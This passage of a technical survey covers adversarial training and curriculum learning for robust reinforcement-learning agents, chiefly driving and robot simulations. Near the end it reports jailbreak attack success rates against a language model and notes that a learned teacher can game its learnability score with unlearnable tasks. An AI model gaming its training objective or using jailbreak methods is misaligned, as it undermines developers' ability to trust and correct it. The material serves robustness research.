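- Changes to the agent's actions prepare it for motors or steering that do not respond exactly as commanded. The adversary of Vinitsky and colleagues could add up to a quarter of the agent's own maximum to each command.
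- False observations prepare the agent for faulty or manipulated sensors. The world stays the same, but the agent acts on a wrong picture of it. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) uses such an adversary for wind farms.
- Control of other road users prepares a driving agent for difficult interactions. In a motorway merging task, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, let the adversary set how aggressively another car accelerates.
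- Control of scenario settings, such as friction or the delay between a command and its effect, prepares the agent for hardware that differs from the simulated version. In a second task, Huang and colleagues' adversary could delay a spacecraft's engine commands by up to ten steps.

Each of these powers exposes the agent to different conditions. An agent trained on false sensor readings, for example, may never have encountered a driver who blocks its lane. Vinitsky and colleagues note that it may be impossible to reproduce large changes in mass or friction by altering motor commands, so their tests partly measured robustness to conditions outside the uncertainty set.

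### An adversary too strong to learn from

A zero-sum adversary is not penalised for creating situations that the agent cannot escape. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) observed the consequences in a simple simulated driving task. A car had to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road while an adversary disturbed its steering and acceleration by up to 20% of their maximum values. Under zero-sum training, some agents became too cautious, and others failed early in training and never recovered. In other cases the adversary always used the maximum disturbance, so the agent learned to counter only that pattern and did badly with others.

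Their remedy was to give the adversary a bonus for keeping each disturbance below the maximum. Early in training, the agent does badly whatever the adversary does, so the adversary gains most by using mild disturbances and collecting the bonus. As the agent improves, mild disturbances no longer disrupt it, and the adversary gains more from stronger ones even after losing the bonus. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the adversary can gain without the agent losing.

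The study tested this bonus with RARL and with fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against an average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. Only fictitious self-play with the bonus did well throughout, so neither the bonus nor the averaging was enough alone. Agents trained with both had no failures against a new adversary trained specifically to defeat them. When the simulated car's steering response or axle positions changed, the combination improved safety but slightly reduced reward. Most of the other adversarial methods did worse than ordinary training in both safety and efficiency in these tests.

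A more recent method, RACER, reduces the adversary's reward for attacking a robot that is already in trouble. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, subtract a risk score from the adversary's reward. The score rises when, for example, a walking robot's torso drops below a safe height. On a running task, this gave higher and steadier returns than training against an adversary whose reward ignored risk. Rewarding attacks on a robot in trouble made training much less stable.

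RACER also addresses a problem in how the agent estimates future returns. Its learning algorithm trains two networks to make this estimate and uses the lower result, to avoid overestimating returns. Attacks widen the gap between the two estimates, which makes the lower one far too low, so RACER adds a penalty for large gaps.

Wu and colleagues tested the finished agents by training new adversaries against them. RACER's average return on the running task was 300, compared with 254 for QARL, the method it builds on. RACER also had the highest average on the other three tasks, though its lead over QARL and RARL was negligible on one. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each average comes from only five training runs, which varied widely. The difference of 46 on the running task is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

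In the wind-farm experiments, the self-play training curve levelled off while the adversary was dominating the agent, so a level curve does not prove that the two sides are well matched.

### Cycling and instability

Alternating updates can also make the two policies cycle. For example, the animal runs left or right in front of a car, which has to swerve to the other side. Let p be the probability that the car swerves right minus the probability that it swerves left, and let q be the same difference for the animal. If a collision counts as −1 and a miss as +1, the car's expected return is −pq. The car's best policy is p = 0, choosing each side half the time.

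Suppose both players improve by small gradient steps of size η. The car changes p to p − ηq and the animal changes q to q + ηp. Then:

(p − ηq)² + (q + ηp)² = (1 + η²)(p² + q²)

The players therefore move further from the solution p = q = 0 with every update. If they take turns instead, they circle around it without settling. Either way, the car keeps learning to avoid an animal that has just changed direction. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic control, one of the simplest families of control problems.

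Huang and colleagues address this by treating training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and a follower responds. The agent is the leader because developers fix its policy before deployment. In the example, if the animal always leans in proportion to the car (q = kp, with k > 0), the car's return is −kp², so a car that takes this response into account can go directly to p = 0.

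For neural networks, let θ be the agent's parameters, ψ the adversary's and f the agent's expected return. The agent then follows the total derivative:

df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ/dθ)(∂f/∂ψ)

Ordinary training uses only the first term. The second term describes how the adversary will respond to a change in the agent and how that response will affect the return. It requires second derivatives, and the computation they need grows with the square of the number of parameters, which is a serious obstacle for large networks.

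Huang and colleagues also changed what the adversary maximises:

w × (−agent's return) + (1 − w) × best achievable return

They estimate the best achievable return by training another agent in the same conditions. With w = 1, the game is zero-sum. With w = ½, the adversary maximises half the agent's regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. This adversary gains nothing from an impossible situation, because the best achievable return is then low as well. Methods that generate dangerous traffic often add an explicit constraint that the situation must be solvable.

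Within about 20 rounds of the merging task, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the main lane before the agent's car could enter it. The agent's reward fell to its minimum and stayed there, and its final policy was to drive to the end of the ramp. With w = ½ and the Stackelberg update, the agent learned to merge and then move immediately to the far lane, away from the other car.

On the spacecraft task, the Stackelberg update gave much steadier training than ordinary alternating updates with the same adversary objective. Values of 0.4 and 0.5 for w worked well, but the agent was too cautious at 0.6 and not robust at 0.

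QARL, by Reddi and colleagues, makes the adversary less competent at first. In each state, the adversary chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(−return/temperature), where return is the agent's expected return after that action. This is the same exponential weighting as in the KL penalty, applied to actions instead of scenarios. At a high temperature the adversary acts almost at random, and as the temperature approaches zero it always chooses the most damaging action. QARL starts with a high temperature and lowers it only while the agent's expected return stays above a set threshold.

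Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 simulated control tasks. Compared with ordinary training, QARL improved performance by 4.2% and robustness to changes in properties such as mass and friction by 48.7%. RARL lowered performance by 5.7% and improved robustness by 10.1%. The researchers also tried gradually raising the adversary's force limit while leaving it fully competent. This lowered performance by 14.7% and robustness by 3.3%, so not every way of gradually increasing difficulty helps.

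QARL's advantage was less clear in later experiments by Wu and colleagues. Against newly trained adversaries, it did slightly worse than RARL on two of four tasks and better on the other two, and most of these differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

### Overfitting to one opponent

An agent may learn to beat its own adversary without becoming robust. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind from the north or south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's actions does not solve the problem, because a little noise leaves the direction predictable and a lot makes the gusts cancel out over time. In both cases, the robot does not learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

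Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained the agent against several adversaries, each starting from different random weights. The algorithm picks one adversary at random for each run and updates each adversary only with data from its own runs. If the agent specialises against one adversary, another can exploit the weakness this creates. In the animal example, one adversary that runs left and another that runs right together produce an even mixture of left and right, which a single adversary with a fixed choice cannot do.

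To test for overfitting, they exchanged adversaries between separate training runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, while agents trained with three did well against both their own and those from other runs. They also tested the agents with changed physics and no adversary. The table gives average returns over ten training runs. "Scaled" means one factor multiplied the torso's mass and another multiplied friction everywhere. "Mixed" means friction was high on some body parts and low on others.

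| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, scaled | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, mixed | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah, scaled | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Four-legged "ant", scaled | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
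| Four-legged "ant", mixed | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries helped the hopper a great deal and the ant hardly at all. Domain randomisation did best on both robots, but it had the advantage of training on the same ranges of mass and friction as the scaled test. On the half-cheetah it did worse than no preparation, because the agent concentrated on very slippery floors and neglected the rest. With a better-chosen friction range, domain randomisation became the best method there too, so adversaries are most useful when the developer does not know which range to randomise.

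On the hopper's mixed test, the return rose as the population grew to three adversaries, then tended to fall as it grew further. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this is because they kept the total amount of training fixed, so each additional adversary left less data for the others. For language-model agents, GPT-Red reverses the arrangement by training an attacker against a population of defenders.

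### Attacks at critical moments

The adversaries described so far can usually interfere at every step, but few moments on a real road are critical. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, which limits the adversary to five attacks in a run of up to 30 steps. The adversary therefore has to learn when an attack will do the most damage.

The task is a left turn across traffic. The agent observes 26 numbers that describe its own motion and that of nearby vehicles, and it controls only its acceleration. An attack has three stages:

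1. The adversary decides whether to attack at this step.
2. If it attacks, it chooses the acceleration that it wants the car to adopt, such as speeding up into a gap that is about to close.
3. An algorithm searches for a small change to the 26 numbers that makes the agent's policy choose roughly that acceleration. This requires full access to the policy network.

The adversary earns reward only for causing a collision, while the agent's reward also depends on its speed, so the game is not zero-sum. A zero-sum adversary could also earn reward by slowing the car down, and some of its attacks would have nothing to do with safety.

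Attacks are rare, so CARRL stores attacked and normal steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. For attacked steps only, it also limits how much the agent's choice of action may change between the true and the falsified observation, as measured by KL divergence.

Wei and colleagues compared CARRL with six other methods. The table gives collision rates for CARRL and three of them: PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no protection; SAC-Lag, which adds a safety constraint; and DARRL, which trains against continuous attacks. Attack strength is the largest change allowed to any of the 26 numbers.

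| Attack strength | PPO | SAC-Lag | DARRL | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 3.7% | 18.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.2% | 31.8% | 51.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 4.4% |
| 0.07 | 90.0% | 61.3% | 65.2% | 38.7% |

CARRL's advantage is large, but its protection weakens sharply at the highest attack strength. There, the collision rate fell from 61.33% to 38.67%. The abstract reports this as a reduction of at least 22.66%, but the figure is in percentage points. CARRL also had the highest success rate in lighter and heavier traffic than it had trained on.

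In another test, the adversary could attack at every step. CARRL had about 27% fewer collisions than a version trained on such continuous attacks, but its success rate was 6.5% lower, so more of its runs must have ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn.

These results come from one simulated junction and the type of attack CARRL trained on. Without attacks, CARRL averaged 10.98 metres per second, 15% slower than PPO's 12.97. A slower car has more time to correct a mistake, so some of the improvement may come from general caution rather than better resistance to false observations.

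### The cost to ordinary performance

DARRL's collision rate of 18.3% without any attack shows that adversarial training can have more serious side effects than a loss of speed. Wei and colleagues attribute this rate to a lack of normal driving in training. Robots can have similar problems. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that disturbances during training can improve robustness, but that the approach is unstable and may slow learning and reduce overall performance. On the ant, training with noise helped against two kinds of adversary but gave worse results than ordinary training under other disturbances.

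Adjusting the strength of each attack to the situation can reduce this drawback. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a narrow bridge in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*. In open terrain, an agent can lose nearly all its sensor information and still recover, but on the bridge the same attack makes crossing impossible. Their method limits attacks so that a chosen share of the return remains achievable. If the best achievable return is 100 without an attack and 0 under the worst one, a share of 0.6 means that a policy adapted to the attack could still reach 60. The agent must estimate these returns as it learns, so the method aims for the chosen share but cannot guarantee it.

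Schott and colleagues tested the method on the half-cheetah with false observations. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength were robust near that strength but not against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training at random strengths protected agents against a wider range of attacks. Agents trained with a preserved share of 0.6 earned higher returns than those trained with either approach at every attack strength tested, and also performed better without attacks. The experiment covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting.

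A learned adversary also makes training take more computation, because it needs its own network and practice runs. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) avoids both by estimating worst-case performance from runs already collected during ordinary training.

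## Curriculum learning: choosing scenarios of the right difficulty

Limiting an adversary's strength indirectly controls the difficulty of training. In curriculum learning, developers measure how well the agent does in each scenario and use the results to choose training scenarios.

### Why scenarios that are always solved or always failed teach little

The argument is clearest for algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task, which are common in training language-model agents. Suppose an agent attempts a web task eight times and earns a reward Rᵢ of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The algorithm gives each attempt a normalised advantage, which *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) defines for tool-using agents as:

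Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training then makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

- If four attempts succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1.
- If one succeeds, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33. The success has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38.
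- If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so implementations usually add a small constant to it, and all eight advantages are zero. The policy gradient is then zero, and the attempts have taught the agent nothing.

*DAPO* (2025), a training system for language models, addresses this by discarding tasks that the model always or never solves and sampling more until the batch is full. The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that an agent with success rate p needs an average of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts to get at least one success and one failure. That is 3 attempts for p = 0.5, about 10 for 0.1 or 0.9, and about 100 for 0.01 or 0.99.

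*Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses the average absolute advantage to estimate how much a model learns from a category of problems. With rewards of 0 and 1, this average is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of attempts in the group that succeed. It is largest when half the attempts succeed.

The argument is weaker when rewards are more detailed. A car that crashes in every run may still get further in some runs than in others, and the training algorithm can learn from the difference.

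### From hand-made curricula to unsupervised environment design

The simplest curriculum is a sequence of stages that the developer writes in advance. Some driving curricula start with few other vehicles and add more at each stage. Another first gives the agent information about what the surrounding vehicles will do next, then gradually withdraws it. *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues, 2025) criticises such curricula for needing a lot of expert effort, and those that add vehicles for neglecting differences in how other drivers behave.

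*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to automate the choice of scenarios. In unsupervised environment design, the developer provides a simulator that has free parameters, such as the positions of obstacles. A teacher sets these parameters to create scenarios, called levels, and a student trains on them.

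The curriculum depends on what the teacher maximises. A teacher that scores all scenarios equally chooses among them at random, which is domain randomisation. In a maze, randomly placed blocks rarely form the long walls that make navigation difficult. A worst-case teacher, which minimises the student's return, tends to put the goal where the student cannot reach it. Dennis and colleagues instead had the teacher maximise the student's regret.

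### The minimax-regret objective

Let θ stand for the parameters of a scenario and U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π in it. If π* is the best policy for that scenario, the regret is:

Regret(π, θ) = U(π*, θ) − U(π, θ)

The teacher looks for the scenario with the highest regret, and the student tries to make that regret as small as possible:

minimise over π: the maximum over θ of Regret(π, θ)

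The two driving policies from the cut-in example show how this differs from the max-min objective. Suppose A and B are the only policies available, and the scenarios now include a crash that neither can avoid.

| Scenario | Return of A | Return of B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Cut-in | −100 | −10 | 90 | 0 |
| Unavoidable crash | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |

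Both policies have a worst return of −100, so the max-min objective ranks them equally. The highest regret is 90 for A and 2 for B, so minimax regret selects B. The unavoidable crash does not affect this choice, because −100 is the best achievable return in that scenario, so the regret is zero.

Dennis and colleagues prove a more general result for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. They assume that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the range of returns within either group. Under this assumption, if some policy succeeds in every solvable scenario, minimax regret selects a policy that does too.

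### PAIRED, prioritised level replay and ACCEL

Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every scenario, which nobody has for a complex task. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second student, the antagonist:

1. The teacher sets the parameters of a scenario.
2. The student and the antagonist each attempt it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
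4. The training algorithm updates the teacher and the antagonist to raise this difference, and the student to reduce it.

If the scenario is impossible, both students fail and the teacher earns nothing. Once the student has mastered the simple scenarios, the teacher can earn a reward only from harder ones. However, the estimate misses solvable scenarios that the antagonist has not yet learned to solve. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tested PAIRED in a car-racing simulator in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* and found that it often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

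Prioritised level replay (PLR) does without a learned teacher. It generates scenarios at random, estimates the student's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates. Training then replays stored scenarios with a probability that *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) gives as:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(age)

The first part favours scenarios with high estimated regret. The second favours scenarios whose estimates are old, because the student may have improved since then. ρ sets the balance between the two.

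PLR usually estimates regret in one of two ways, both using the student's value network, which predicts future returns. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which results exceeded the network's predictions. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the student has achieved in the scenario.

Jiang and colleagues improved PLR by training the student only on replayed scenarios and using new random ones only for scoring. Training on random scenarios can improve the policy in typical conditions at the expense of its worst-case regret. If training only on replayed scenarios reaches an equilibrium, where neither student nor teacher can gain by changing alone, the student has a minimax-regret policy. The student also did better on unfamiliar mazes and on tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits.

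Random generation seldom produces complex scenarios in a large design space. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small changes to scenarios with high estimated regret, such as adding a block to a maze, and keeps the new versions that also have high estimated regret. This works if similar scenarios have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built increasingly complex mazes, and its students solved nearly all the held-out test mazes, while students trained with PLR solved less than 80%.

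### Sampling scenarios by learnability

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the usual estimates of regret often select the wrong scenarios. They compared these estimates with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate in a scenario. Here p is the chance of a successful attempt the student can learn from, and 1 − p is its room for improvement. Learnability is also the variance of the student's result when success is scored as 1 and failure as 0.

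Rutherford and colleagues tested mainly on JaxNav, which simulates a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles, using a laser distance sensor. Across 2,500 JaxNav maps with success rates from 0 to 1, MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and positive value loss correlated only weakly. They suspect that the student's value network makes poor predictions because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

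They also measured the scenarios that each method had stored, averaged over training. Sampling for Learnability (SFL) is their own method.

| Scenarios | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.01 | 69% |
| Stored by PLR, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
| Stored by PLR, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| Stored by ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| Stored by ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
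| Selected by SFL | 0.22 | 59% |

Learnability can be at most 0.25. The scenarios that PLR and ACCEL stored were hardly more learnable than a random sample, and the student had already mastered most of them.

SFL measures success rates directly. For a single JaxNav robot, it runs the current policy on 5,000 random maps, keeps the 100 with the highest learnability, trains on those for 50 updates and then repeats the search. The search adds little computing time because it simulates thousands of maps in parallel and does not update the policy. A full training run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR.

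Rutherford and colleagues tested SFL on JaxNav with one robot and with four, on Minigrid mazes, and on XLand-Minigrid, where the rules and goals change between tasks. For their main robustness test, they generated 10,000 random solvable scenarios, then re-measured each policy's success rate on the ones where it had done worst. SFL had the highest success rate on these scenarios with a single robot, on Minigrid and on XLand-Minigrid. It also beat the other methods with four robots. However, all methods had similar average success over the full set of scenarios with a single robot, and most results on hand-designed Minigrid mazes were also similar.

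Further experiments suggest that the problem was the estimates of regret rather than regret itself. In a task where the agent can only succeed or fail, the regret in a solvable scenario is essentially the failure rate, 1 − p. With a single robot, a teacher that used this score and sampled only solvable maps did about as well as SFL. The same score did badly when the sample also included unsolvable maps.

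A version of SFL that gave equal learnability scores to all scenarios with success rates strictly between 0 and 1 did worse than the original but still beat PLR and ACCEL on JaxNav. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out scenarios that the student always or never solves.

### Three teachers compared

Suppose a teacher can choose from five scenarios, with success rates p of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The table compares three scores: a worst-case score of 1 − p, learnability, and the tent-shaped score 1 − 2|p − ½| that Hashmi and colleagues use to reward their task-writing model. The percentages show the share of training each scenario would get if the teacher sampled in proportion to the score.

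| Success rate | Worst-case | Learnability | Tent-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (40%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| 0.1 | 0.9 (36%) | 0.09 (21%) | 0.2 (14%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (20%) | 0.25 (58%) | 1 (71%) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 (4%) | 0.09 (21%) | 0.2 (14%) |
| 1 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

The worst-case teacher gives the largest share of training to a scenario that may be impossible. Learnability and the tent-shaped score rank the scenarios identically because both depend only on how far p is from one half, as p(1 − p) = ¼ − (p − ½)² shows for learnability. A teacher that keeps only the highest-scoring scenarios would therefore choose the same ones with either score. The difference between the scores matters when they are used as sampling weights or as a reward for the teacher.

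All three scores depend on an estimate of p. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) rewards its question-writing model based on eight responses per question. A student with a true success rate of 10% fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, and the scenario then appears to have no learnability. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses the tent-shaped score without checking whether answers are correct. Its p is the share of responses that agree with the most common answer, so a question to which the model always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, as if the model had mastered it.

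A learned teacher can also exploit the score. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues that a sufficiently intelligent teacher can reach its target success rate with tasks that teach nothing useful. For example, a task that depends on guessing a coin toss has a success rate of one half, which gives it the highest possible learnability, but no policy can do better, so the true regret is zero. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to simulators without such randomness.

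### Developments in 2025 and 2026

The guarantees for PAIRED and PLR apply only if training reaches an equilibrium, and neither method ensures that it will. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, developed a method called NCC that provably converges under certain conditions. Its teacher maintains a probability yᵢ for each scenario i in a stored set. If sᵢ is the scenario's score, the teacher maximises:

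Σ yᵢ sᵢ − α Σ yᵢ log yᵢ

The second term rewards variety, so the teacher does not put all the probability on a single scenario. At the maximum, yᵢ is proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). This is the KL-penalised adversary's exponential weighting, with the score in place of the negative return and α in place of the temperature.

For a fixed set of scenarios, the variety term gives the teacher a single best response to any policy. If the teacher also learns much faster than the student, NCC finds a policy that small gradient steps can barely improve. The proof covers regret but not learnability, because raising the student's return always lowers its regret but may raise its learnability. The proof also does not cover the practical version, which replaces low-scoring scenarios during training.

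NCC did better than earlier methods in two of three test domains. The largest gain was on XLand-Minigrid, but only when NCC used learnability as the score. On Minigrid, where the researchers could calculate true regret, NCC with regret was clearly the most robust method in the worst solvable mazes. Regret may therefore be the better score where developers can calculate it.

Researchers have also used learnability to train language models. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) used it to select mathematics questions, and the model reached the same performance as without this selection in a third as many training steps.

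A student may fail to learn even when the scenarios chosen for it are suitable. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained students on simulated physics tasks. In the most complex setting, PLR kept giving high priority to scenarios with low learnability. Meanwhile, the student's network weights grew and its predictions became worse at ranking outcomes. The researchers limited the size of the weights and had the network predict returns as categories instead of single numbers. These changes improved results with PLR, SFL and ACCEL without altering how any of them chose scenarios. The experiments do not prove that growing weights caused the problem, but they show that the curriculum is not always the cause of a poor result.

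### An automatic curriculum for driving

Abouelazm and colleagues applied the teacher–student idea to junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. Their teacher controls the surrounding vehicles while the student drives using a camera and a laser scanner. A difficulty setting λ runs from 1 (easiest) to −1 (hardest) in nine steps. Leaving aside a small minimum weight on each part, the reward for each surrounding vehicle is:

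(1 − K)(1 − |λ|) × its own driving reward + K λ × the student's driving reward

K is close to 1 near the student and falls towards 0 with distance. At λ = 1, nearby vehicles are rewarded when the student does well, so they help it through. At λ = 0 they mostly pursue their own goals, and at λ = −1 they are rewarded when the student does badly.

The teacher and the student train in turn, for ten iterations each. Before the student's turn, an optional recalibration step tests the student at every difficulty level and chooses a starting level. The traffic becomes harder when the student succeeds in more than 75% of runs and easier when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. The student also has a 30% chance of practising at an easier level, to prevent forgetting.

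The researchers trained on seven junctions and tested on three others. The table compares the student trained with the full curriculum, including recalibration, to one trained in CARLA's ordinary rule-based traffic. The curriculum student's result comes first in each pair.

| Test traffic | Success | Collisions | Time-outs | Speed (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% / 76% | 21% / 3% | 0% / 18% | 2.21 / 1.35 | 0.16 / 0.59 |
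| Teacher, λ = 1 | 65% / 43% | 31% / 38% | 4% / 18% | 1.81 / 0.81 | 0.43 / −0.15 |
| Teacher, λ = 0 | 45% / 47% | 53% / 53% | 0% / 0% | 1.73 / 0.86 | −1.13 / −1.72 |
| Teacher, λ = −1 | 40% / 41% | 58% / 59% | 0% / 0% | 1.63 / 0.82 | −2.41 / −2.62 |

Abouelazm and colleagues' figures contradict their conclusion that the curriculum led to safer driving in rule-based traffic. The curriculum student collided seven times as often there as the other student and earned less reward. It did drive faster, and it earned more reward in the teacher's traffic, which resembled its training. The researchers criticise the other student for waiting until the junction was clear. Waiting explains its time-outs, but it also kept its collisions at 3%.

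The curriculum adjusts difficulty by success rate alone, so a time-out and a collision count as equal failures. They also count equally in a curriculum based on the predicted chance of success, like that of Mei and colleagues. SAGE, another driving method, instead sets the intensity of attacks by a schedule.

### Half-solved scenarios and dangerous ones

Choosing scenarios that the agent solves half the time does not reliably select the dangerous ones. Suppose a car misses its exit half the time, and each miss lowers the return by 10. In a particular cut-in scenario, the same car collides 1% of the time, and each collision lowers the return by 110. If a perfect driver would always succeed in both, the scores are as follows, where G is the loss from a failure.

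| Score | Missed exit | Cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Regret, G(1 − p) | 5 | 1.1 |
| Variance of the return, G²p(1 − p) | 25 | 120 |

The missed exit scores far higher on learnability, although a 1% chance of a serious crash would be unacceptable on the road. It also scores higher on regret, even though regret takes the loss into account. The cut-in scores higher on variance because variance squares the loss. For tasks with more than two outcomes, Monette and colleagues use a related score based on the standard deviation of returns, but they reduce it for scenarios whose average return is unusual. That adjustment could move some dangerous scenarios back down the ranking.

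One defence of learnability is that training on half-solved scenarios prepares the student for harder ones. SFL's results on the worst solvable scenarios support this. However, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They added a key and a locked door to Minigrid mazes. The student could ignore both in most random mazes, but in a few it had to fetch the key to reach the goal. SFL did badly on test mazes that required the key, and PLR with either of its usual estimates did very badly. Dangerous traffic may present the same problem, since few of its scenarios need a special skill.

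Mead and colleagues replaced the estimate of regret with one based on points in a run where the results fell well short of the value network's earlier predictions. Such a shortfall suggests that the student missed a better course of action. They set the score to zero if the student has never solved the maze. With this estimate, PLR beat all the existing methods on the key mazes. A learned teacher that builds the maze as the student explores it did even better, but training took about four times as long.

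Another reply is to reserve part of the training for the worst solvable cases. The strong results for true regret on Minigrid favour this, but the developer needs a way to tell very hard scenarios from impossible ones. Giving a score of zero to any scenario the agent has never solved excludes the impossible ones, but it also excludes solvable ones the agent has not yet learned to solve. For a cut-in, the developer could start with a wider gap, where the agent sometimes succeeds, and narrow it as the agent improves.

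Developers could also multiply learnability by the harm that a failure would cause. In the example, the cut-in would need a weight about 25 times that of the missed exit to receive equal priority. Rutherford, Monette, Mead and their colleagues did not test such a weighting, and someone would have to decide how many missed exits are as bad as one crash. Raising the crash penalty in the reward does not always have the same effect. In a group of attempts with only two outcomes, normalised advantages are the same whether the penalty for failure is 10 or 110, because the calculation divides by the standard deviation. The weight therefore has to affect how often the scenario appears or how much each update counts. Even then, 92% of groups of eight attempts at the cut-in would contain no collision.

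## Measuring robustness: new attackers, repeated attempts and rare failures

A good result against the training adversary may only mean that the adversary is weak, so developers need to test whether an agent is robust against opponents from outside the training run. They also need enough attempts to expose rare failures.

### Every agent against every adversary

A cross-evaluation table has a row for each trained agent and a column for each adversary. Suppose three separate training runs each produce a driving agent and an adversary, and the developer then tests every agent against every adversary. The crash rates might be:

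| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 4% | 45% | 12% |
| Agent 2 | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| Agent 3 | 41% | 52% | 3% |

Crash rates on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where each agent faces its own training adversary, average 4%. The other six cells average 33%, and this gap indicates overfitting. Agent 3 has the lowest crash rate against its own adversary but the highest against adversaries 1 and 2. Adversary 3 is weak, since no agent crashes in more than 12% of runs against it. An agent's worst result is a better guide to its robustness than its training result, and by that measure agent 2 is best, with a crash rate of 38%.

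Vinitsky and colleagues exchanged adversaries between runs in this way, and ADV-0's developers also cross-evaluated their driving agents. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) includes a small table for language models and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its own rules. After training, a Qwen model had an attack success rate of 11.3% against its own training attacker. Against three outside attack methods, the rates were 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3%, compared with 45% to 62% for the untrained model. Much of the protection carried over, but it was weakest against the method whose attacks least resembled those in training. A rival defence did slightly better against that method (23.4%) but far worse against the other attackers.

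Attackers can also overfit to the defenders they train against. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that attackers trained without a learning defender did worse against defenders they had not trained on. A fair results table therefore needs varied agents as well as varied adversaries.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, when KataGo was running at a superhuman setting. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go.

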